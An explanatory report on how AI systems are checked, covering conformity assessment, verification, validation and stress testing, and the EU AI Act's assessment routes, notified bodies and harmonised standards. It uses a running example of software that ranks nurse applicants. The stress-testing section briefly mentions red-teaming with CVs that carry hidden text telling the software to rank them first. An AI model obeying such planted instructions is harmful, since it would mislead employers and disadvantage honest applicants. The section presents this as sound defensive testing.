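# Conformity assessment, verification, validation and stress testing as policy tools for AI systems

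## What are these instruments, and what does each set out to show?

Conformity assessment, verification, validation, sensitivity analysis, stress testing and interoperability testing are procedures for examining a product, process or organisation on which other people will rely. Most are older than artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers verify and validate aircraft software, supervisors stress-test banks, and certification bodies assess lifts and pacemakers. Lawmakers and supervisors now ask for similar checks on AI systems, including medical software, credit models and automated vehicles. Each procedure uses different criteria, so a system can do well on one and badly on another, although a company may use "tested", "validated" and "certified" to mean much the same thing.

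Suppose a company develops software that ranks job applicants and sells it to a hospital group that recruits several hundred nurses a year. The software scores each application and produces a ranked list, and recruiters invite the top twenty applicants to interview.

Different people want to know different things about this system. A regulator wants to know whether it meets the legal requirements, while the company's engineers want to know whether it matches its specification. The head of recruitment cares whether it is suitable for hiring nurses. A rejected applicant may ask what would have changed the ranking. The hospital's IT manager worries about whether it will cope if ten thousand applications arrive at once one night, and whether it will work with the hospital's existing personnel system.

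### Six instruments

Conformity assessment is a procedure for showing that something meets specified requirements, and it ends in a formal statement to that effect. This definition is based on *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary standard numbered ISO/IEC 17000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). A requirement can be any stated need, detailed or general. The thing assessed can be a product, a process, a set of data, a person or an organisation.

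Assessors follow a fixed order. They first select what to examine, which here might be one version of the ranking software, its technical documents and a sample of past rankings. They then determine the facts by testing, inspection or audit. That evidence is reviewed for suitability and adequacy, and a decision is made on whether it demonstrates that the software fulfils the requirements. If it does, the assessor issues the statement, a step that ISO/IEC 17000 calls attestation. The assessor may repeat parts of the work later to keep the statement valid, and can suspend or withdraw it. The result depends heavily on the requirements. If they don't include fair treatment of career breaks, a statement of conformity gives no information about how the software treats them. ISO/IEC also note that the statement is not in itself a legal guarantee. For AI systems in the EU, the AI Act sets both the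 requirements and the procedure.

Verification is checking that a system meets its written specification. The specification of the ranking software might require it to give the same application the same score every time, ignore dates of birth, read CVs in three languages and process a thousand applications in ten minutes. Because verification compares the software only with its specification, an engineer can do it without knowing anything about nursing, but it will not reveal a need that the specification omits.

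Validation checks whether a system meets the needs of a particular intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which the provider says it is made. Suppose a hospital uses software to rank job applicants. It needs nurses with a current professional registration, some of whom must be willing to work nights. Software developed around office jobs could meet its whole specification and still rank good nurses low because they spent three years caring for a parent. Because validation is specific to a use, a law firm could conclude little from the software's success with nurses.

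Sensitivity analysis measures how much an output or a conclusion changes when inputs, parameters or assumptions change. An analyst might delete a two-year gap from an applicant's CV and run the ranking again, or reduce the weight on years of experience and count how many applicants drop out of the top twenty. The analysis has no pass mark, so someone has to judge separately whether a change is acceptable. A hospital hiring nurses wants an applicant's rank to fall steeply if their registration lapses, but a steep fall when only the postcode changes needs explaining.

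A stress test examines an AI system, a firm or a whole financial system under deliberately severe conditions. A financial supervisor, for example, may estimate how banks would fare in a deep recession. For the ranking software, severe conditions could mean a flood of applications, badly scanned documents, or CVs with hidden text instructing the software to put them first. Testing with such CVs is a form of red teaming, in which people attack or misuse a system on purpose to find its failures. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), a paper on how to organise such exercises, follows the US cybersecurity agency CISA in treating red teaming as part of a wider programme of testing and evaluation. It also recommends that red teams look past immediate outputs to slower effects, such as changes in how users behave. In the hospital, recruiters might gradually stop reading applications ranked below twentieth,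 which no single run of the software would reveal.

An interoperability test checks whether separately built systems can exchange information and use it correctly. If the ranking software sends the personnel system a "1" for the best applicant, but the personnel system treats higher numbers as better, the hospital will invite the wrong people even though every message arrives intact.

| Instrument | Question about the ranking software | Yardstick | Usual evidence | Output |
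|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment | Does it meet the legal requirements? | Requirements in a law or standard | Technical documents, test reports, audits | Formal statement of conformity, or a refusal |
| Verification | Does it match its specification? | The written specification | Test results, design and code reviews, sometimes proofs | Finding on each specified item |
| Validation | Does it suit this hospital's recruitment of nurses? | Needs of the intended use | Trials with recruiters and real applications, interviews, data on later hires | Judgement of fitness for that use |
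| Sensitivity analysis | What would change its rankings? | A baseline ranking; no built-in pass mark | Repeated runs with something altered | Size of the change from each alteration |
| Stress test | What happens under severe conditions? | A chosen scenario, sometimes with a minimum to maintain | Overload runs, attacks, simulated crises | Record of what held and what failed |
| Interoperability test | Does it work with the hospital's other software? | An agreed interface and the meaning of each data field | Exchanges between the actual products | Result for that combination of products |

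The rows overlap in practice. A stress test can verify a specified capacity, and its report can go into the file for a conformity assessment. The rows differ in the conclusion people draw from the evidence.

### Two vocabularies for verification and validation

Verification and validation cause particular confusion because two professions use the words differently.

The engineering usage comes from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management. Verification checks what developers have built against its specification, and validation checks it against its intended use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has adopted this usage for AI. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing and evaluation, gives a commercial example of each. A software company seeks verification that the system it developed meets a client's specifications.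 An organisation buying an AI system validates that the system meets its business needs.

Bodies that check claims use "verification" and "validation" differently. Their standard, ISO/IEC 17029, *Conformity assessment* (2019), defines a claim as information that a client declares, whether in a report, a project plan or a set of figures. Verification confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, while validation confirms that a claim about a future use or outcome is plausible. Existing applications are largely environmental, such as checking claims about greenhouse gas emissions, but the standard lists artificial intelligence among possible new ones.

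The two usages are closely related. ISO/IEC 17029 takes both definitions from ISO 9000, adding "of a claim" to each and "future" to the one for validation. These additions shift the assessor's attention from a system to a statement about it.

In the hospital's case, the instruments can give very different results. Suppose the company claims that last year, at three other hospitals, 70% of the applicants its software placed in the top twenty passed their interviews. A body verifying this claim would recount from the records, looking for errors large enough to influence someone relying on the figure. It could properly confirm the claim even if the software breaks its own specification by reading dates of birth, since the claim was about interviews.

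Now suppose the company forecasts that its software will halve the time this hospital group takes to fill a post. A body validating that claim would examine the assumptions and methods behind the forecast, such as how many applications the group receives, how its recruiters work today and whether earlier clients resemble it. The evidence may come from simulation. If the body finds the forecast plausible, the company may advertise its software as validated. An engineer reading the advertisement would wrongly think that someone had shown the software to be suitable for recruiting nurses at this hospital.

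ISO/IEC 17029 does not cover design verification and validation under ISO 9001, the quality-management standard that companies apply to their own work, or validation steps within a laboratory's testing. Under ISO/IEC 17029, a certificate attests conformity for a defined period, while a validation or verification statement confirms a claim only as of the time the statement is issued. A programme's rules can also set how much confidence the statement should give, for instance "reasonable" or "limited" assurance.

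Outside the standards committees, it is easy to miss the boundary between the engineering sense of "verification" and "validation" and the sense that applies to claims, especially since the 2020 edition of ISO/IEC 17000 added both words and defined them in terms of truthfulness and plausibility. In their technical report on assessing AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC discuss differences between definitions as one of the gaps they found. Most rules for AI concern systems, so the engineering sense is the safer default. Where the object is a statement, "verification of a claim" adds only a few words and prevents a serious misreading.

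### Where testing fits

Testing has no row in the table because it is a way of gathering evidence that several of the instruments use. In NIST's terminology, evaluation is the general term for determining, in numbers or words, whether and how far something meets a set of criteria, using a defined and documented method. Verification and validation are evaluations with different goals. Testing is one of many methods for carrying out an evaluation. It is a strict method because it measures defined characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure, as when assessors score an AI system on how many items in a fixed dataset it answers correctly.

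The hospital could therefore validate the ranking software partly without testing, by interviewing recruiters and watching them use it. Even extensive testing by the company would not validate the software if the dataset has no bearing on nurses. NIST's example of a combined approach starts with interviews to find out what users need, then uses benchmarks to measure the system against those needs.

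Of the six instruments, only verification and validation are among the four terms that NIST defines. One of NIST's examples of testing is close to a stress test, in which assessors send a system many queries at once to see how it performs under load. By the same logic, a sensitivity analysis or an interoperability test would count as testing when it follows a repeatable procedure. An improvised red-team attack would not, although it could still be part of an evaluation with clear criteria.

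NIST's broadest term is evaluation, whereas ISO/IEC 17000's is conformity assessment, which covers testing, inspection, verification, validation and certification. In NIST's scheme, a conformity assessor who checks an AI system against a standard is one of many evaluators. The two schemes can coexist, but a sentence such as "validation is part of conformity assessment" is correct in ISO/IEC 17000 and odd in NIST's scheme.

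NIST's account of AI supply chains also helps explain why verification and validation often fall to different people. A model's developer knows the model well but seldom knows how resellers and end users will apply it. End users know their own requirements but lack the developer's technical insight. In the running example, the company is well placed to verify but cannot validate for the hospital without the hospital's help.

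A poor choice of object can undermine any of these checks. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether its system is secure but examines only the model, leaving out the infrastructure around it. A similar mistake with the ranking software would be to study the scoring model but ignore the program that extracts text from CVs and the recruiters' habit of stopping at twenty.

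Some aims are hard to measure. Evaluators can reduce user satisfaction, another of NIST's examples, to narrow metrics suitable for automated testing, or they can keep it broad and explore it through surveys. Narrow metrics tend to be more reliable, meaning that repeated measurements agree, but they may be less valid because they capture less of what the evaluator wanted to know. NIST adds that some requirements will never be precise enough to verify, that formal verification of large models is generally not achievable, and that many findings about AI will be probabilities that hold for only a limited time.

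All this is still a proposal. NIST intends to turn the outline into a full draft and submit it to the US committee that takes part in international AI standardisation. The usual consensus process would then determine whether it is adopted. At the end of July 2026, NIST still listed only an outline for testing and evaluation, but it had released a public draft of the project's other document, on public documentation of models and datasets.

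### A four-stage method for designing an evaluation

The outline sorts concepts. A separate NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), covers how to design an assessment. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation that follows the framework creates its own "TEVV-Athlon", a set of Events and Tools for testing an AI system. These produce data on Blocks, the draft's term for units tied to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

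*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026), a consultant's commentary, names the method's four stages. In "articulate and organize", the organisation states its objectives and arranges the evaluation around them. The hospital might want to know whether recruiters who rely on the list overlook good nurses. In "define and construct", the organisation decides what to measure and how. The hospital might plan to have senior nurses rank a batch of applications without seeing the software's order, and to run a trial on two wards. In "apply and measure", it carries out those plans. In "synthesize and interrogate", it interprets the results for the decision it has to make, here whether to keep using the software and with what precautions.

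According to Marks, the draft recommends several complementary methods along with testing in real conditions, and warns about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once people target it. The draft contains no standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks concludes that nobody should aim to show that a system has "passed TEVV", and would rather have managers ask what an evaluation was meant to find out and what it left untested.

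That is sound advice for a buyer, but it fits validation better than conformity assessment. A conformity assessor needs requirements set in advance, whereas two hospitals that follow the framework faithfully may measure different things and get results that no regulator could compare. The draft therefore complements a legal procedure and could not easily replace one.

NIST accepted comments until 6 October 2026. The definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification were first on its list of topics for comment, so the agency does not regard its own terms as settled. Readers looking for a revised version may need to search under another name, because in September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as reported in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's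 *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft in a differently numbered series, already uses "SI" in its title.

### Who does the checking

ISO/IEC classify conformity assessors by their relation to the thing under assessment. In a first-party assessment, the provider checks its own product, or hires an outside consultant who works under its control. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as the hospital group does when it examines the ranking software before buying. ISO/IEC also place consumer organisations in this group, along with regulators who protect consumers and the public. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

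The name of the formal statement that ends an assessment depends on who issues it. A provider that attests to its own product makes a declaration. Certification is attestation by a third party about a product, process, person or organisation. ISO/IEC 17000 has no special term for a statement by a second party.

Accreditation is also a third-party attestation, but it applies to the assessor. It demonstrates that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. CEN and CENELEC describe a chain of supervision in which accreditation bodies, which follow ISO/IEC 17011, examine certification bodies, which in turn examine products against the law or a technical standard. Certification bodies are themselves examined against standards such as ISO/IEC 17065, which covers product certification and which the two organisations identify as the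 preferred basis for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems under the AI Act. In these terms, the ranking software could be certified but not accredited. If the company's brochure uses the word "accredited", the hospital should find out which body holds the accreditation and for what kind of work, because a laboratory accredited to test data security may not have shown that it can judge how software ranks nurses.

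## What does a conformity assessment under the EU AI Act involve?

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a conformity assessment means demonstrating whether a system that the Act classes as high-risk meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. This is narrower than the ISO/IEC definition. The company that makes the ranking software will assess the software itself, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which manufacturers use to indicate that a product meets EU requirements. It will not need a certificate from an outside body to sell the software to a hospital in the EU, though makers of facial recognition systems and medical devices may have to involve one.

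None of this is compulsory yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including the ranking software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

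In the preamble, the European Union blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment arrangements. The postponement covers the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and providers' duties. Article 43, which sets out the assessment routes, is in a later section and kept its original date of August 2026. It formally applies already, but no system falls under it until the classification rules take effect.

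### Which systems need an assessment

An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires a third party to assess the product. Software that looks for tumours on scans is a typical case. The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude features that only improve convenience, efficiency or performance, unless their failure would endanger health or safety. Software that shortens the wait for a lift would probably be excluded, but software that stops the doors closing on a passenger would still count. Machinery is now treated separately, and the Commission has to add matching AI requirements to the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

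A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including biometrics, education, policing and employment. Sorting job applications is one of the listed uses. A provider may still exempt its system if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement alone, but must record it and enter the system in an EU database before sale. Authorities can ask to see the reasoning. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. Software that scores applicants on their work history almost certainly profiles them, so its provider has to go through the whole procedure.

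### What the provider has to show

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, contains the current requirements.

Article 9 requires risk management throughout the system's life. The company would list foreseeable harms, such as low rankings for nurses who took time off to raise children. It would reduce those harms by design where it can and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the software before sale "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The company chooses both, but they must suit the intended use.

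Article 10 requires datasets for training, validation and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The company must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take measures against them. "Validation data" here has its machine-learning meaning, the data developers use to tune a model during development, so good validation data does not show that anyone has validated the software for recruiting nurses.

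The remaining articles deal with records, users and performance:

- Article 11 requires technical documentation, which the company must complete before sale and then keep up to date.
- Article 12 requires the software to log events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it worked.
- Article 13 requires instructions that give the hospital the software's intended use, its tested accuracy and the circumstances likely to reduce that accuracy.
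- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee. Recruiters must be able to understand the software's limits, disregard its ranking, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.
- Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

These articles set hardly any numerical thresholds, so a provider has to decide what is "appropriate", "sufficiently representative" or "acceptable", with help from harmonised standards where they exist.

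The technical documentation is the main evidence in every assessment. Annex IV lists its contents, which include the system's design and development, data, test results, risk management and the plan for monitoring it after sale. Smaller companies may provide the documentation in a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The company must keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market.

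A quality management system covers how the company works. Article 17 lists thirteen aspects of it, including design verification, test and validation procedures, data management, incident reporting and a statement of which managers are responsible for what. An assessor therefore looks at both the AI system and the organisation behind it. A well-run company can still produce a bad system, and a company without reliable procedures may produce a good one but fail to maintain its quality.

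### Three assessment routes

Article 43 determines who does the assessing.

| | Internal control (Annex VI) | Notified body (Annex VII) | Procedure for a regulated product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Stand-alone systems other than biometric ones; biometric systems if the provider has applied the relevant standards | Biometric systems in other cases, or by the provider's choice | AI covered by product laws such as those on medical devices |
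| Assessor | The provider | A notified body or, for police, immigration and asylum authorities, a market surveillance authority | Whoever the product law prescribes, often a notified body |
| Outside access before sale | None | Technical file; datasets where relevant; the trained model as a last resort | Similar access when a notified body takes part |
| Certificate | None | Up to four years, renewable | Up to five years, renewable, where a notified body certifies |

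The European Commission's *Annex VII* requires a notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and technical file, and then to keep the quality system under surveillance. The body can demand more evidence or tests, and must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It can obtain the trained model only after exhausting other reasonable means. If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again.

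The product procedure adds the AI requirements to an assessment that the manufacturer would need anyway. A company selling software that reads medical scans would go through the medical device procedure, and its assessor would also check the software against Articles 8 to 15 and examine the quality management system. One technical file and one declaration cover both laws. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where a product law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers do not have to apply the matching parts of the AI Act.

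Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid third-party assessment by applying harmonised standards. The amendment preserves that option, and putting a high-risk AI component into a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to hire a notified body. To use the option, however, the manufacturer must also apply harmonised standards, or the Commission's substitute "common specifications", that cover all the AI requirements. Until those exist, the option is of little practical use for products containing high-risk AI.

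Whichever route applies, the provider finishes by drawing up an EU declaration of conformity, in which it states that the system meets the requirements and takes responsibility for its compliance. It then attaches the CE mark, in digital form if the product is software. When a notified body is responsible for the assessment, its identification number follows the mark. A buyer who sees a CE mark with no number can infer that the provider assessed the system itself.

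The last step is registration, which involves no official approval. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems enter themselves and their systems in the EU database before sale. They register critical infrastructure systems in national registers instead, and systems for policing, migration and border control in a non-public part of the EU database.

A market surveillance authority can allow a system onto its national market before the assessment is complete for exceptional reasons, such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must first conclude that the system meets the requirements.

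### When a biometric system needs a notified body

Biometric systems are the only stand-alone systems for which the Act can require assessment by a notified body. These systems identify people remotely (for example, by finding a face in a crowd), sort people into categories by their physical features, or infer their emotions. The group excludes software that only confirms a person's claimed identity, as when someone unlocks a phone.

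A provider that has applied the relevant harmonised standards, or common specifications where applicable, may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body in these cases:

- No harmonised standards exist and no common specifications are available.
- The provider has not applied the harmonised standard, or has applied only part of it.
- Common specifications exist in place of a standard, but the provider has not applied them.
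- The Commission has published the standard with a restriction. Here the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

A missing standard therefore leads to more outside scrutiny of biometric systems. If no standards or common specifications are ready on 2 December 2027, every provider of a new facial recognition system for crowds will need a notified body. For the ranking software, the company assesses itself with or without a standard, but without one it has to work out in more detail what it is assessing against. The arrangement for biometrics is easier to defend, because an outside assessor is most useful when the requirements are vague.

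### How many notified bodies are there?

The amendment does not list how many bodies have been designated under the AI Act. For a current list, a provider has to consult NANDO, the Commission's public database of notified bodies. Designation appears to have started slowly. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies, and that the bodies themselves expect delays for medical devices that use AI.

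To become a notified body, an organisation applies to its national notifying authority, which assesses its independence and competence and then notifies the Commission. The amendment added a list of 22 codes that define what a body may assess. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to technologies, including one for emerging techniques such as AI agents. A body qualified to assess AI that sorts images may therefore need another code to assess AI that generates text.

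The list has no code for recruitment. The ranking company could not obtain a notified body's certificate under the Act, because Article 43 assigns its software to internal control. It could pay for private certification, but that would not replace its own assessment or declaration.

To relieve the shortage, the European Union gave bodies already notified under product laws the power to assess AI in those products, provided that someone has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and one application can cover several product laws. The preamble describes the power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the product rules start to apply. Article 43 sets only a deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body whose application is still pending after the 18 months would keep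 the power.

The Commission's AI Office is formally in charge of third-party assessment for some systems. These include certain high-risk systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission delegates the work to notified bodies, so this arrangement does not increase the number of assessors.

### The ranking software under internal control

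Under Annex VI, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the company first checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines the technical file to judge whether the software meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the software after sale are consistent with the file.

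A compliance manager might spend several weeks comparing the file with the Act and asking engineers for missing test results. Annex VI requires no new tests and does not prevent the person who wrote the file from also assessing it. If the manager is satisfied, the company signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark to the login page and registers the software. A hospital group that is a public authority must also register its use of the software.

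On the day of the sale, nobody outside the company need have checked:

- whether the training and test data resemble the nurses who will apply;
- whether the company looked for the right biases, and what it did about those it found;
- whether its accuracy thresholds were demanding enough, or whether it chose them after seeing the results, which Article 9 forbids;
- whether the tests took place as described and the reported figures are right;
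- whether the remaining risk is acceptable to anyone except the company;
- whether recruiters can oversee the ranking in a working day, with several hundred applications to get through;
- whether the version on sale is the version in the file.

The hospital can check some of this before buying, which ISO/IEC would call a second-party assessment. If it is a public body or provides a public service, it must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the software. It will depend largely on information from the company for that assessment, and the Act gives it no right to inspect the training data.

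### How long an assessment lasts

A notified body's certificate expires after four or five years at most. An assessment under internal control remains valid until the provider makes a "substantial modification" to the system, which then requires a new assessment.

The Act defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended use. If the company starts selling its ranking software for choosing which nurses to promote, that new use requires a new assessment. A hospital that makes such a change itself can become the provider under the Act. The original company must then provide documents, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. That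 exception is unlikely to help a company whose software was high-risk from the start.

If a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider has determined in advance and described in the technical file do not count as substantial modifications. The company could write that the software will retrain every month on recruiters' decisions, within stated limits on accuracy and on differences between groups. This avoids a new assessment each month, but it also gives the company a reason to describe future changes as broadly as it can. Under internal control, no outsider reviews that description before sale.

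Between assessments, the main safeguard is post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews information from the system's use. The company might compare interview results across hospitals, find that the software ranks night-shift nurses too low, and correct it. The provider must also report serious incidents, including breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The original Act called for a binding template, but the new one is voluntary. This gives providers more freedom to fit monitoring to their systems but makes their plans harder for authorities to compare.

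#### Designs already on the market

The longest-lasting exemption is for systems on sale before the rules apply. If the company lawfully sells one copy of the ranking software before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same "type and model" afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Union made explicit in 2026 that later units share the status of the first. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change, so a public hospital would eventually be buying assessed software while a private clinic might not.

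This favours companies that sell early and then change their systems as little as possible. That is hard to keep up for most software, since a product whose design never changes will fall behind its competitors. But an employer could still be using an unassessed system well into the 2030s.

#### When is a changed system still the same system?

There is a good argument that the Act has no clear test for this. It was worded for products such as lifts, which have model numbers and leave the factory finished. "Type and model" is harder to apply to a subscription service that keeps the same name but changes every week. The Act also uses two standards, "substantial modification" for systems that have been assessed and "significant changes in their designs" for older ones, and does not define the second.

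Suppose the company replaces the language model that extracts text from CVs. Average accuracy stays the same, but one applicant in six moves into or out of the top twenty. The intended use has not changed, and the software may still meet every figure in its instructions. The change can be read as leaving compliance unaffected, so that the old assessment stands, or as making the bias tests in the file out of date. The company cannot determine which reading is right without repeating much of the assessment, but the test for reassessment was meant to settle whether that work was needed. A series of small updates raises the same difficulty, because each may be harmless compared with the last version while together they make the software very different from the version in the file.

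However, any fixed threshold, such as a percentage of altered outputs, would suit some systems badly, and a change of intended use is usually easy to recognise. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, which could settle the common cases. They would be most useful if they required providers to compare each update with the version originally assessed. For now, the provider decides whether a change is substantial, and pays for a new conformity assessment if it decides that it is.

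### Should providers assess themselves?

Self-assessment gives providers a conflict of interest, because a company that finds its own software non-compliant has to delay a sale. The requirements are also loose enough for an honest employee under pressure to find in the company's favour. The people with most at stake are poorly placed to notice a mistake. A nurse rejected by hiring software, for example, has no access to the technical file and does not know how the software ranked other applicants. Legislators accepted that biometric systems need an outside assessor when standards are missing, and the same reasoning seems to apply to hiring software.

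Defenders of self-assessment can point out that a third-party assessment of every system in Annex III, repeated after every substantial modification, would be expensive, and hardest for small providers to afford. Assessors are also scarce. If some member states have yet to appoint the authorities that designate notified bodies, sending all recruitment, credit and education software to those bodies would create a long queue and delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. An outside assessor would not guarantee a better answer either, because a notified body works largely from the provider's own documents, is paid by the provider, and knows the system less well than the provider's engineers do.

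Another argument for self-assessment is that the Act replaces an outside check before sale with liability and the threat of a much more thorough check afterwards. By signing the declaration, the company assumes responsibility, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Market surveillance authorities can demand the technical file, the datasets and, under stricter conditions, the source code. They can also order a system off the market.

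How well that threat deters providers depends on how likely they are to be caught. When a lift or toy injures someone, the authority knows where to look. Unfair rankings leave no such evidence, and the incident reports that might reveal them come from the provider. The liability argument is therefore weakest for systems like the ranking software, which do a little harm to each of many people without their knowledge. The shortage of assessors is a stronger reason for self-assessment in 2027, but the shortage is temporary.

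Under the Act, as Osborne Clarke's text shows, the Commission can extend Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other stand-alone systems without new legislation by Parliament and the Council, although either can object. It must consider how well internal control has prevented harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. Under a partial extension, notified bodies might examine only the data and bias tests of recruitment systems, which would cost much less than a full assessment. The Commission would need evidence to justify an extension. No provider has to complete an internal control before December 2027, so authorities will have to start inspecting technical files soon after that date to gather this evidence.

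## Who decides what a conforming AI system must achieve?

The ranking company will have to declare that its software is accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level, but the AI Act does not set a figure. EU product law normally leaves such details to harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the Commission's request to support an EU law. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard for the AI Act was in place, and it covers how a provider runs its organisation. For now, the company decides most of what "appropriate" means, and the standards still in preparation may leave it much of that freedom.

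### From a request to a presumption of conformity

Since 1985, EU legislators have set the essential requirements for products and left standards bodies to work out the technical detail. For AI, the Commission sent its request for standards to CEN and CENELEC in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force, and amended the request in June 2025. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. These members appoint the experts on the joint AI committee, JTC 21.

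In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how a standard normally comes about:

1. Experts in JTC 21 draft the text. Seven Commission officials follow the work and advise on the law, but they neither draft nor vote.
2. CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment on the draft through a national standards body.
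3. The national members take a formal vote, and ratification follows.
4. The Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request.
5. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission has cited a standard, authorities presume that a provider following it meets the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Following the standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses another method has to show that it is good enough. If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a cited standard, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

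The Commission does its own check, using criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain reproducible tests. Its requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. These criteria suit a lift cable, whose breaking load any competent laboratory can measure, better than software that evaluates nurses. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

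### The first standard

CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for standards under the AI Act, then an extended deadline of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The first standard they completed was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the Act.

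Following EN 18286 is evidence about the organisation, so someone still has to measure how well the software performs. Even if the ranking company follows the standard fully, a version of its software that overlooks a third of the suitable nurses could go through every step correctly, as long as the company's own threshold allows it.

Harmonised standards normally include an Annex ZA, which matches their clauses to legal requirements. A provider should consult it before relying on EN 18286 for anything beyond Article 17. Even for Article 17, which covers quality management, the presumption of conformity is not entirely clear. In a recital to its 2025 request, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15. Yet the Commission also assessed an older international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a possible basis for a presumption on quality management, which implies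 that a standard can provide one. It found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's. A company therefore gains no presumption from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The other standards, including those on risk management, data, accuracy and robustness, and cybersecurity, were still in development in October 2026. In January, the accuracy and robustness standard, prEN 18229-2, was still at the drafting stage. The Commission could fill the gap with its own common specifications, but in February it had no plans to do so. It was considering guidance instead, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

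### What an accuracy figure leaves open

A finished standard on accuracy might not contain a number either. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, expect it to cover how providers select, measure and document their metrics, but to leave the hardest judgements to providers. In machine learning, "accuracy" means the share of all predictions that are correct, but the Commission uses the word more broadly in its request for standards, to mean how well a system performs its intended task.

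The difference matters most when a system looks for something rare. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues give the example of a melanoma detection app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is so uncommon in the general population that a program that never detected it could score about as well.

They identify four choices behind any such result: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to test on, and what score is good enough.

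#### Two metrics, two winners

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the hospital group, and a panel of senior nurses judges 100 of them suitable. The company tests two versions of its software, each of which sorts the applications into a shortlist and a rejected pile.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 80 | 180 |
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 64 | 90 |
| Suitable applicants rejected | 36 | 10 |
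| Unsuitable applicants shortlisted | 16 | 90 |
| Accuracy (correct decisions out of 1,000) | 94.8% | 90.0% |
| Recall (share of suitable applicants found) | 64% | 90% |

Version A has higher accuracy, and version B has higher recall. Both metrics are defensible. Interviews wasted on unsuitable applicants lower accuracy but don't affect recall. But a program that rejected all 1,000 applicants would have the same 90% accuracy as version B, even though the hospital would hire nobody.

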